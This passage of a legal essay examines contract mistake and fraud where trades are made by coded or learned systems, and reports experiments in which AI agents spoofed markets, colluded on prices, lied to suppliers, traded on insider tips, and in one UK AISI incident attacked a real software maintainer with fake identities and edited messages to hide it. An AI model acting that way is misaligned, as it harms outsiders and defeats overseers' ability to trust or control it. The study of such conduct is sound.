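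In two later prosecutions, a false statement was harder to find because the defendants had exploited how a platform's software worked. The first concerned Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that made loans automatically through its code. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then used contracts tied to that token as collateral to borrow cryptocurrency worth about $110 million. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

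In 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which leaves open whether Eisenberg had manipulated the market. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a false statement.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes two falsehoods that prosecutors had alleged. The first was that Eisenberg's use of a function called "borrow" implied he would repay. Judge Subramanian answered that Mango Markets had no terms of service and had not required users to promise repayment, so the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". The second was that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that the platform had measured the value itself,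 so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

In their appeal, the prosecutors challenge the first answer more than the second. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide included instructions to pay interest and keep a "health ratio" above zero until the loan was repaid. If users had read that guide, the judge was wrong to treat the word as an arbitrary label. But a minimum ratio can also be the point below which a platform will seize the collateral, and a borrower who accepts that risk has not necessarily promised to repay.

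The prosecutors also compare the platform's code with the software that banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled the platform and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's withdrawals. This is a good answer to the suggestion that nobody can defraud a program, because a person who lies on an online loan application deceives the bank even if no employee reads it. It does not answer Subramanian's objection that Eisenberg had not lied.

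The judge's reasoning about the collateral is less convincing. The platform recorded the token's market price accurately, but Eisenberg had created that price by trading with himself. The exchange also displayed Coscia's orders accurately, yet they misled everyone who saw them. The difference may be that Coscia lied about his own intentions, while Eisenberg let the platform rely on a price. That distinction is weak if Eisenberg moved the price so that the platform would rely on it.

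The argument that the code permitted everything also has limits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) observes that what a platform's code allows can shape what its users expect of each other, and so affect whether one of them has committed fraud. But some of Eisenberg's alleged manipulation took place on other exchanges, where traders had never agreed to Mango's terms. Subramanian did not think Mango's code was relevant to whether Eisenberg's conduct there was lawful.

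The second prosecution, *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, concerned programs that made money at other traders' expense. On the Ethereum blockchain, a "sandwich" bot looks for somebody's pending purchase, buys the same asset first, and sells after the purchase has pushed up the price. A service called a relay passes a proposed block containing the bots' transactions to a validator, the computer that adds the block to the chain. The relay keeps the transactions hidden until the validator has signed the header, a short summary of the block. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran a validator, and in April 2023 they used it to take $25 million from the owners of such bots.

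The alleged lie was in the header, which the brothers had signed with false entries. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports that a prosecutor told the jury at their 2025 trial that "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money", on Ethereum or anywhere else. On that view, the case depended on what the bots' owners could expect of an honest validator. The defence said that the brothers outsmarted other traders in an unregulated market and stayed within the rules of the software. The jury could not agree on a verdict.

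*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and money laundering in November 2026. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), the result depended on a bug in the relay, because the false entries had no effect on what the relay did. If the relay would have behaved the same way whatever those entries contained, they did not help the brothers get the money. This reasoning is narrower than the slogan "code is law", which people have applied to both cases. A false entry could still be the basis of a fraud charge if a relay checked it and, as a result, released something it would otherwise have kept hidden.

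The brothers' acquittal is probably final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. Eisenberg's position is less secure because a jury had already convicted him, so an appeal court could restore its verdict on wire fraud without another trial. The latest reported step in his case is the brief that prosecutors filed on 22 December 2025.

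## Why the programmer's knowledge says less about learned behaviour

Lawyers could ask Boonen why he had typed 10 BTC, and Coscia why his programs withdrew a large order as soon as somebody began to accept it. Both men had to explain rules that a person had deliberately put into the software. A learned system may contain no such rule. Its prices come from training on data or rewards, and even the people who trained it can be surprised by them.

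### How a learned trader arrives at a price

In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, Jerrold Soh (2023) compares two simple formulas for predicting whether an offender will reoffend. A programmer writes the first by hand. It multiplies the number of previous offences by a weight of 2 and the number of violent ones by a weight of 3, then adds the offender's age at first conviction.

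The second formula uses the same facts, but a computer sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values, often zero, predicts what a group of past offenders did, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds it might settle on 1 for previous offences, 1.5 for violent ones and −0.1 for age. A late first conviction now lowers the score instead of raising it, as it did in the handwritten formula. The programmer can explain why he chose 3 for the handwritten formula, but nobody chose 1.5, which the computer reached only because it fitted the data.

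A neural network combines many such formulas in layers, with each layer using the results of the one before, and a large network can have billions of weights. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, describes a network that quotes a price for a share from its current market price, trading volume, and recent high and low. Training reduces the gap between the network's quotes and those the programmer wanted. The programmer therefore supplies the right answers for the training examples, but not for a market unlike any of them.

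Reinforcement learning trains software without giving it the right answers. The software tries actions, often in a simulated market, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Repeated adjustments make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the designer's role in building a market maker this way. The designer decides what information the software receives, such as the gap between buying and selling prices and the size of its own holdings. The designer also chooses which actions are available and defines the reward, which here reflects trading profits and the value of the holdings. Training then determines which action the software takes in each situation.

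Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a more elaborate market maker to maximise revenue while controlling its holdings. It could place orders of different sizes at several prices. They tested it in three simulated markets, with traders who bought and sold at random, traders who reacted to an immediate imbalance between buy and sell orders, and traders who followed a running average of that imbalance. Cheridito and Weiss chose the objective and the other traders but did not write down what the software should quote for each state of the order book.

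The software learns only from the conditions in its simulated market. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) builds changing conditions into its simulator and argues that this can improve performance in adverse markets. An exchange outage could be one of those conditions. If the designers leave it out, the system's prices during an outage are a side effect of weights adjusted for ordinary trading. If they include an outage with buyers who will pay any price, a reward for profit will push the system towards absurd offers. In either case, the system can quote 10 BTC without anyone having chosen that price.

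| Step | What people decide | What nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What earns a reward, such as profit with a penalty for large holdings | How the system will earn it |
| Data or simulated market | Which traders and conditions to include | What the system will do in conditions they left out |
| Adjusting the weights | The method, and when to stop | The value of each weight |
| Testing | Which situations to try, and who receives the results | What the system will do in situations they did not try |
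| Release | Whether to use the system, in which market and within what limits | Each order within those limits |
| Further learning | Whether to allow it | Each later change to the weights |

Programmers and users can find out what a trading system does when the order book is empty by testing it with one, even if they don't understand the network's weights. A firm can also hand-code a limit that blocks any sale at, say, more than twice the price on other exchanges. Tan therefore overgeneralises in arguing that a network's opacity puts its future behaviour beyond what its programmers and users can control or reasonably foresee. Opacity is a more serious obstacle in situations that nobody thought to test.

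### Repeatable behaviour and chosen behaviour

In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal called B2C2's software deterministic because it always produced the same output from the same input. The judges restated this as meaning that the software "will do just what it was programmed to do" and could not develop its own responses. Both descriptions fitted the software, but they refer to separate properties, and a program can have either without the other.

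Developers can freeze a network's weights once training ends, and Soh points out that the same input then always produces the same output. Tan accepts this, and counts a network as non-deterministic only if it keeps adjusting its weights after release. Suppose a frozen network offers ETH at 10 BTC whenever the order book is empty. Its behaviour is as repeatable as that of Boonen's software, but nobody chose the price and perhaps nobody knew about it.

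Suppose Boonen had told his software to pick its fallback price at random between 9 and 11 BTC, so that competitors could not guess it. The same empty order book would produce a different price each time. A court could still ask him everything that Quoine's lawyers asked, because he chose the range and knew the software might pick any price in it.

The programmer test therefore depends much more on whether somebody wrote the behaviour than on whether it is repeatable. If we work backwards from the output of a frozen network, as the majority did, we go from the price to the weights, and then to the training data and the reward. The person who chose the reward can say why he rewarded profit, as any trader could, but not why the price was 10 BTC. If the firm kept a copy of the network and recorded its inputs, experts can rerun it and show that it would quote the same price again. That is good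 evidence of how the system behaves, but not that anyone knew it would behave that way.

Technical explanations have a similar limit. *Explainable machine learning* (2020), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, describes tools that simplify a learned system to show how its inputs affect its output. Such a tool might show that the system would have quoted 0.04 BTC if the book had held five more orders. This helps explain the price but doesn't give any person's reason for it. The article also notes that a learned system may have many programmers and a long development process, and concludes that what the programmer knew before release "may only help so far".

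When a system keeps learning, its behaviour moves even further from what the original programmer had in mind. Yeo and Farmer's idea is that the programmer's state of mind continues until the trade, but this works only while the code stays consistent with that state of mind. A network that adjusts its weights every night changes without anyone deciding on the change, and by the time of a disputed trade it may behave quite differently from the system its developers tested.

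The difference between handwritten and learned software is a matter of degree here. If the programmer in Tan's example had included an empty order book among the training examples and given 10 BTC as the right answer, he would have chosen the price almost as directly as Boonen did. A handwritten program can also be complex enough to surprise its author. The first layer of B2C2's software alone chained together 12 trading strategies. For either kind, a court has to find out whether somebody chose the disputed behaviour or at least foresaw it.

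Thorley expected the rules on knowledge to develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer was creating artificial intelligence and could be said to have "a mind of its own". That phrase is little help in deciding a case, because a system can be unpredictable without knowing anything in the legal sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reads the majority's decision as requiring the relevant state of mind to belong to a natural or legal person. SCL quotes a more confident remark from a 2018 UK Supreme Court judgment, that courts used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation will be able to do the same for robots. But a corporation's governing mind consists of people, whereas with a learned system the court can identify all the people involved and still find that none of them knew about the behaviour.

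### Four sales during an outage

Four imaginary cases show how much this matters. In each, a firm uses a learned system to sell ETH on an exchange. The exchange loses its price feed overnight, the ordinary offers run out, and the system sells ETH at 10 BTC, 250 times the market price. Nobody at the firm learns of the sale until morning.

- Case A: the firm tested the system before release, but no test showed it selling at such a price.
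- Case B: an automated test produced a report showing that the system would do this in an outage. The operator read the report and kept the system running.
- Case C: the same test produced the same report, but nobody opened it.
- Case D: the system is an AI agent built on a language model, which is a learned system that produces text. The agent recorded in its log that the buyer's system looked broken, then made the sale. Nobody had read the log by then.

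Assume also that the outage made the buyer's software bid 10 BTC instead of the 0.04 BTC the buyer intended. That is a mistake about a term of the contract, like the S$66 price in the printer case. Without such a mistake, the buyer would lose at common law in all four cases, whatever anyone at the selling firm knew.

### The programmer test in the four cases

The *Quoine* majority framed the programmer test for deterministic algorithms, and Tan sees a gap in Singapore law for contracts made by non-deterministic ones. A court could apply the existing test to a frozen network, or extend it to one that is still learning. In either case, it would first have to decide who counts as the programmer, because nobody wrote the pricing rule. The nearest equivalents are the people who chose the objective and the training conditions. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the algorithm.

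In case A, the people who trained the system did not know that it would offer ETH at 10 BTC, so they cannot actually have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept. The buyer could argue that they should have known, because exchanges do lose their price feeds and a competent developer would have tested the system on an empty order book. A court might agree, since at this stage the test covers what a programmer ought to have contemplated. But the programmer must also have been acting to take advantage of the mistake. People who never considered such a sale were not trying to profit from one, and a general wish to make money cannot be enough, because every trading program is built to make money. Since the operator also learned nothing before the sale, nobody knew of the mistake, and the buyer therefore loses.

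The operator in case B knew something, but his knowledge is close to Boonen's. Boonen also knew what his software would do if the order book emptied, and B2C2 still won because he had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake. The buyer in case B therefore needs evidence of why the operator kept the system running. If he told a colleague that the next outage would pay for the whole year, a court could find that he knew any buyer would be mistaken and meant to profit from it, which would make the contract void at common law. If he thought outages too rare to justify taking the system offline, he was careless, and the buyer would probably lose. The operator's position is weaker than Boonen's in one respect, because Boonen could explain the purpose of his price. Nobody chose the price in case B, so the operator can explain only why he tolerated it.

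In case C, the firm had the same information, but nobody read it. The buyer could succeed by proving wilful blindness, for example that the operator avoided opening the report because he suspected what it would show. An operator who was merely busy does not have actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge depends on when the report arrived. If it arrived while the developers were still training the system, the court can ask what they ought to have contemplated, and they ought to have read their own test results. If a routine test produced it after release, only knowledge "actually acquired" counts under the majority's rule, and nobody acquires knowledge from an unread report. Even an early report does not prove that anyone intended to exploit the mistake. The operator in case C is therefore in a safer legal position than the operator in case B, who read the report as his job required.

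A court cannot attribute the log entry in case D to the firm as knowledge, because the AI agent that wrote it, unlike the sixth printer buyer's brother, is not a person. The log looks like the best evidence in any of the four cases, and a court would easily find actual knowledge if a human dealer had noted that the other side's system seemed broken and then sold to it at 250 times the market price. But the people who trained the language model may never have thought about ETH, and the people who deployed it had not read the log. The programmer test therefore gives the same result as in case A, even though the firm's own records correctly describe the buyer's problem.

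The log entry shows that signs of a breakdown were available before the sale, and that a person reading the log at the time would have seen them. It does not establish that the agent sold *because* the buyer's system looked broken, since a language model can give an explanation that does not match how it arrived at an action.

### The reasonable-trader test in the four cases

Mance's test leads to the same result in all four cases, because a reasonable trader who knew of the price and the outage would see at once that a fundamental error had occurred. The court does not have to decide who counts as the programmer, whether anyone opened the report, or the legal status of an agent's log entry. SCL sees this as an advantage for machine learning, because a court can decide from external events without looking inside the system.

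As in *Quoine*, the selling firm's reaction in the morning could help the buyer, and in case D the log would support the argument that the error was obvious. The court could set the contract aside in equity unless harm to the seller or an outsider, or the buyer's own carelessness, weighed too heavily against relief. The buyer would need to rely on Mance's view of knowledge, but not on his view that equity can help with mistakes about circumstances, because this mistake concerns a term.

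The drawback of treating the cases alike is that the operator in case B, who may have hoped for an outage, ends up in the same position as a firm that had no warning. This is acceptable if the only remedy is to return the bitcoin in exchange for the ETH, since an innocent seller loses only a windfall. It would be much harder to defend if the court were awarding damages or imposing a penalty, where it should matter whether anyone knew. Mance also proposed his test in a dissent, for a dispute between deterministic programs, though his objection to leaving out the market circumstances applies at least as well to learned systems.

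### The choices people still make

Some writers would say these cases make the problem look worse than it is. Soh argues that a learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, learning method, task definition and inputs in use, and that developers, operators and users make choices about all of these. He would expect anyone who claims a system acted autonomously to prove it. The court would then look at everyone who shaped the behaviour, and might attribute a contract to whoever contributed most. Mik (2022) similarly considers in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* that existing legal principles easily accommodate automated contracting, and Zhai takes the same view of unexpected outputs.

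Soh shows how much can depend on how people describe a system. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons". By 2020, although the technology had not become any simpler, it was emphasising that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. Australian judges disagreed similarly about Google's search engine. In a 2012 defamation case, a judge in Victoria held that Google intended to publish what its automated systems produced, because it had designed them to do that. In a different case ten years later, most judges in the High Court of Australia thought that Google's part in communicating the material was not active enough to make it a publisher.

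Under the reasoning in the 2012 case, a firm intends every sale its learned system makes because it built or bought the system to make sales. That is a sensible basis for holding the firm to its contracts, but it does not establish that the firm knew a buyer was mistaken. Soh notes that in the 2012 litigation Google had received notice of the defamatory material, so nobody had to infer its knowledge from the design of the search engine.

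The same difficulty affects choices about limiting and releasing the system. In case A, the buyer's lawyer can ask why the firm set no maximum price. Probably nobody thought of it, which is careless but not unconscionable. Soh focuses mainly on fault and liability, and his approach is well suited to finding the person who should have prevented the sale. But that person may have known nothing, and the programmer test requires someone who knew, or should have known, and was trying to profit.

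Soh's argument works better where people build the exploitation into the training. Suppose the designers fill a simulated market with traders whose price feeds have failed, and reward the system for charging those traders as much as they will pay. The designers do not know what price the system will quote in a real outage, but they have planned the exploitation as deliberately as a programmer who codes it by hand. The majority's test would cover these designers, because they expected mistaken buyers and trained the system to take advantage of the mistake.

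A firm can do the same thing with a written instruction to an AI agent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is mainly about how courts should interpret contracts, suggests that intent may migrate "upstream" to the instructions people give, but does not claim to have solved the problem. If the firm in case D had told its agent to look for counterparties with broken systems, the instruction would show a human intention that the log cannot show. An instruction only to trade profitably would show no more than the reward for profit did in case A.

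Agents can also do more than the systems Soh had in mind, such as Sophia, a humanoid robot that could only respond to text with more text. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt rejects the older description of an agent as a machine that simply responds to its programming, because agents can already deceive people, for instance by withholding information. Experimenters have since seen agents do this without being asked to. This behaviour also comes from training, as Soh could reply, but calling it "programming" makes the word include conduct that no programmer wrote or wanted. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement left open how liability should work for agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

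Tan worries that firms will use non-determinism to get around the law of mistake. A firm would not need a system that keeps learning after release to do so. If B2C2 had used a frozen network to set the price instead of having Boonen type it in, its software would still have been deterministic, but Quoine could not have cross-examined anyone about why the asking price was 10 BTC.

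## Experiments with agents that manipulate, collude and lie

Software can exploit people even if nobody trained it to. Researchers have given learned systems ordinary goals, usually profit, and found that some adopt tactics that would be unlawful if a person used them on purpose. Most of these experiments took place in simulated markets and businesses. The most serious case happened on the open internet in July 2026, when an AI agent assigned to solve a security puzzle tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code.

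### Spoofing that nobody coded

Coscia had to ask a programmer for his decoy orders. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, examines whether a market maker's algorithm would learn the same tactic by itself. In their November 2023 model, the algorithm is rewarded for profit and penalised for holding too large a position in a share, much like the market maker that Cheridito and Weiss trained. Its decisions at each step depend on its holdings and on whether the order book leans towards buyers or sellers. It can place orders at the best current prices, but the designers gave it no specific action for spoofing.

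The lean of the book compares the shares that traders want to buy at the best price with the shares on offer:

lean = (shares wanted − shares offered) ÷ (shares wanted + shares offered)

The book is buy-heavy when the lean is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. With 300 shares wanted and 300 offered, the lean is 0. An order to buy another 600 raises the lean to 600 ÷ 1,200, or 0.5, which makes the book buy-heavy.

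Other traders respond to the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. On Nasdaq in April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy, 0.176 times when it was balanced and 0.060 times when it was sell-heavy. A market maker who wants to sell therefore has a reason to place a large buy order first, because buyers then arrive about three times as fast as when the book is balanced. The algorithm spoofs if it learns to follow a large order on one side of the book with an order on the other, even though each order would look innocent by itself.

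Spoofing emerges in the model if large orders can tilt the order book, the market maker tolerates enough risk, and there is a gap between the best buying and selling prices. Risk tolerance matters because somebody may accept the decoy order, leaving the algorithm with more shares than it wanted. Cautious market makers therefore avoid spoofing, and its use increases with risk tolerance. As the price gap narrows, spoofing is worthwhile over a smaller range of risk tolerance, and with no gap it is never worthwhile. Cartea and colleagues found that in every Nasdaq stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof at some range of risk tolerance. When two market makers train such algorithms, the algorithms can also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

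A firm could thus choose its risk tolerance for ordinary commercial reasons and unknowingly determine whether its software manipulates the market. The model also produces a kind of decoy that doesn't fit well with the American definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel the order. Sometimes the algorithm gains if a trader accepts the large order, because the tilted order book helps it resell quickly. Even a human trader who used that tactic could truthfully deny an intent to cancel.

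These results describe the best strategy, which any successful learner would eventually adopt. But Cartea and colleagues did not run a trained program on an exchange, and real software may never find it. The Nasdaq figures also reflect reactions to orders in general. Spoofing would be less profitable if traders learned to recognise decoys.

However, trained programs have discovered spoofing in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a study in which a reinforcement learning trader, trained simply to maximise profit, learned to spoof provided it could place and cancel orders. In another study, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as legitimate market making. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites Shearer and colleagues (2022), whose profit-seeking trader learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled others about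 market conditions. It also cites a more encouraging result from Wang and Wellman (2020), in which a spoofer could adapt to evade improving detectors, but its decoys then became less effective.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested how spoofing affects other traders. Before trying to train a trader not to spoof, the study ran a hand-written spoofer in various configurations, and an honest version for comparison, over 1,160 simulated trading days. Traders that read the order book lost money to the spoofer, and their losses grew with the size of its decoy orders, up to a limit. Traders that ignored the book benefited slightly, probably because the book readers had been exploiting them before.

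More recent work studies other kinds of manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) identifies one possible source: a trader may be able to profit from its own effect on the price if that effect is not proportional to the size of the trade. The paper still treats when and how such manipulation arises as a central open question.

### How prices rise without an agreement

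Competition law generally forbids firms from agreeing on prices. It is much harder to apply when each firm sets its own price and all the prices end up high, which economists call tacit collusion. Modern research on tacit collusion by software began with a 2020 experiment by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. In a simulated market, they set up competition between simple pricing programs that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action will earn in each situation. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

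Suppose two sellers each earn £10 a day at the competitive price and £15 at a higher one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns £22 that day, but the rival then lowers its own price, and both earn £10 a day until prices recover. Undercutting gains the seller £7 on the first day and loses it £5 on each day of low prices, so it is worse off if low prices last two days or more. A program can learn this by trying price cuts and recording the results. It needs a memory of recent prices and a goal that gives enough weight to future profit, but it does not need to communicate with the other seller.

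*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which speculators with private information about an asset traded through reinforcement learning. The programs sustained collusive profits by reacting too weakly to this information. For example, if speculators know that a share trading at £100 is worth £110, a large purchase by one of them raises the price and reveals the information. If they all hold back, the price stays low for longer and they earn more in total. Other traders can then learn less from prices about what the asset is worth, and the market becomes less liquid.

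Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways for this to happen. The programs may hold back because aggressive trading brings retaliation, as in the pricing example, but this works only if prices are not too efficient and the speculators' informational advantage is not too great. They may also hold back because they all learned the same mistake, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". For example, a program that loses money on a few bold trades early in training may stop making them and never find out that they are profitable on average. Programs trained in the same way can share this bias, and it persists even in efficient markets. Retaliation resembles how a cartel disciplines its members, but shared mistakes can raise profits just as well without any program responding to what the others do.

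Agents built on language models can also keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had such agents set prices against each other. Two agents that gave weight to future profits raised prices 22% above the competitive benchmark. With three agents the increase was 36%, although they took longer to reach it. The increase fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Giving two agents different data cut the increase from 22% to 7%, and pairing language-model agents with Q-learning programs prevented lasting coordination. On these figures, the danger is greatest where a few sellers use similar systems and have similar information.

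In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), agents acted as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. Letting some of the sellers message each other made collusion more likely. Its likelihood also depended on the model and on instructions about urgency or oversight. Once sellers discuss prices, the conduct is no longer tacit. If people had sent the messages, a competition authority could use them as evidence of an agreement.

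High profits alone do not prove collusion of either kind. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that profits can exceed the competitive level for unrelated reasons. Earlier studies compared the programs' profits with those in every possible equilibrium, where no seller could do better by changing only its own strategy. That comparison is feasible in a simplified model but very difficult in a realistic electricity market, so the 2026 paper combines several criteria. The percentages from small simulated markets are therefore poor predictions of how the same software would affect real prices.

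### Business agents that mislead suppliers and customers

Unlike a trading program, which can mislead others only through its orders, an agent built on a language model can make false statements in plain English. In an early demonstration in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had the language model GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. The model received an inside tip about a coming merger. Although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading, it traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, without being told to do either.

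Later tests gave agents a whole business to run. The best known, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, was created by the company Andon Labs. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Each model does this five times. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agent starts with $500, sends and receives between 3,000 and 6,000 messages in a run, and is scored entirely on its final bank balance. In an "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay each other.

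Most of the published examples concern successive versions of Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, more than its rivals from OpenAI and Google. Claude World, a fan site, reports that the model won a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. In fact it had bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented lower quotes from other suppliers, and its review of the year listed withholding refunds as a successful strategy.

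In the arena, Opus 4.6 organised its three competitors into a price cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the agent sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. The agents agreed on prices by message, so this collusion was not tacit.

The agent's instructions make these results less surprising. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Nobody told it to lie, but a human employee might also read those words as permission to be less scrupulous. The test therefore shows how the model interprets an aggressive instruction, but is weaker evidence of what it would do if its employer simply asked it to run the business well.

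Later versions did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive practices but still sometimes fixed prices. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, and was the only one of three models in the arena to propose price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

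Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of about $11,182 in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says it did so while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. But TechFeed attributes the record to the version of the test that has no rival agents, so broken agreements cannot explain it. In the arena, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows how much of the money came from deception. Nor does Opus 4.8's poor score show that honesty reduces earnings, because that model also handled its memory differently.

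The suppliers and customers in these tests were simulated, and the most striking examples are individual messages picked from very long runs. Still, several versions of Claude made false claims about competing quotes. These claims matter more for contract disputes than the prices do, because a supplier who lowers a price in reliance on one has a familiar kind of complaint.

### An attack on a real software project

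The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered in July 2026 that its tests had reached real people. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous computer activity.

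In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, apparently to reach its target through software that other people rely on. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

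Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but UK AISI had not specifically told it not to, having assumed that models with safety training did not need such an instruction. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The error made extreme methods more likely but does not fully explain them, since agents also used them when the description was correct.

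UK AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that its victims were real. During the attack, the agent had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the incident would look more like a factual mistake than indifference to harm.

### Telling the model that its target was real

UK AISI tested this explanation and published the results in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with no connection to the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or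 stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet.

The researchers then had the model continue its task with each edited summary, while another program simulated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they used the same summaries but asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four of the edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits in place.

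An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, although the prohibition appeared in the agent's own notes and partly contradicted the rest of them. In normal use, such a rule would more often appear in the operator's or user's instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

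Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 did not. But the size of the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

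Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent too. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the target was fake. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they acknowledge this is difficult to establish.

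To find out how common such attacks were, the researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. All of them were supposed to attack only a specified target:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
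| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models had different reasons for the zeros. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack was off limits, but newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

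GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. The model might behave differently if it thought the results of its actions were real, and in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the correct statement that they were fabricated. But Mythos 5 had treated real people as simulated, so a model that would harm only people it believes are simulated could still harm real ones.

### Predicting conduct and explaining it

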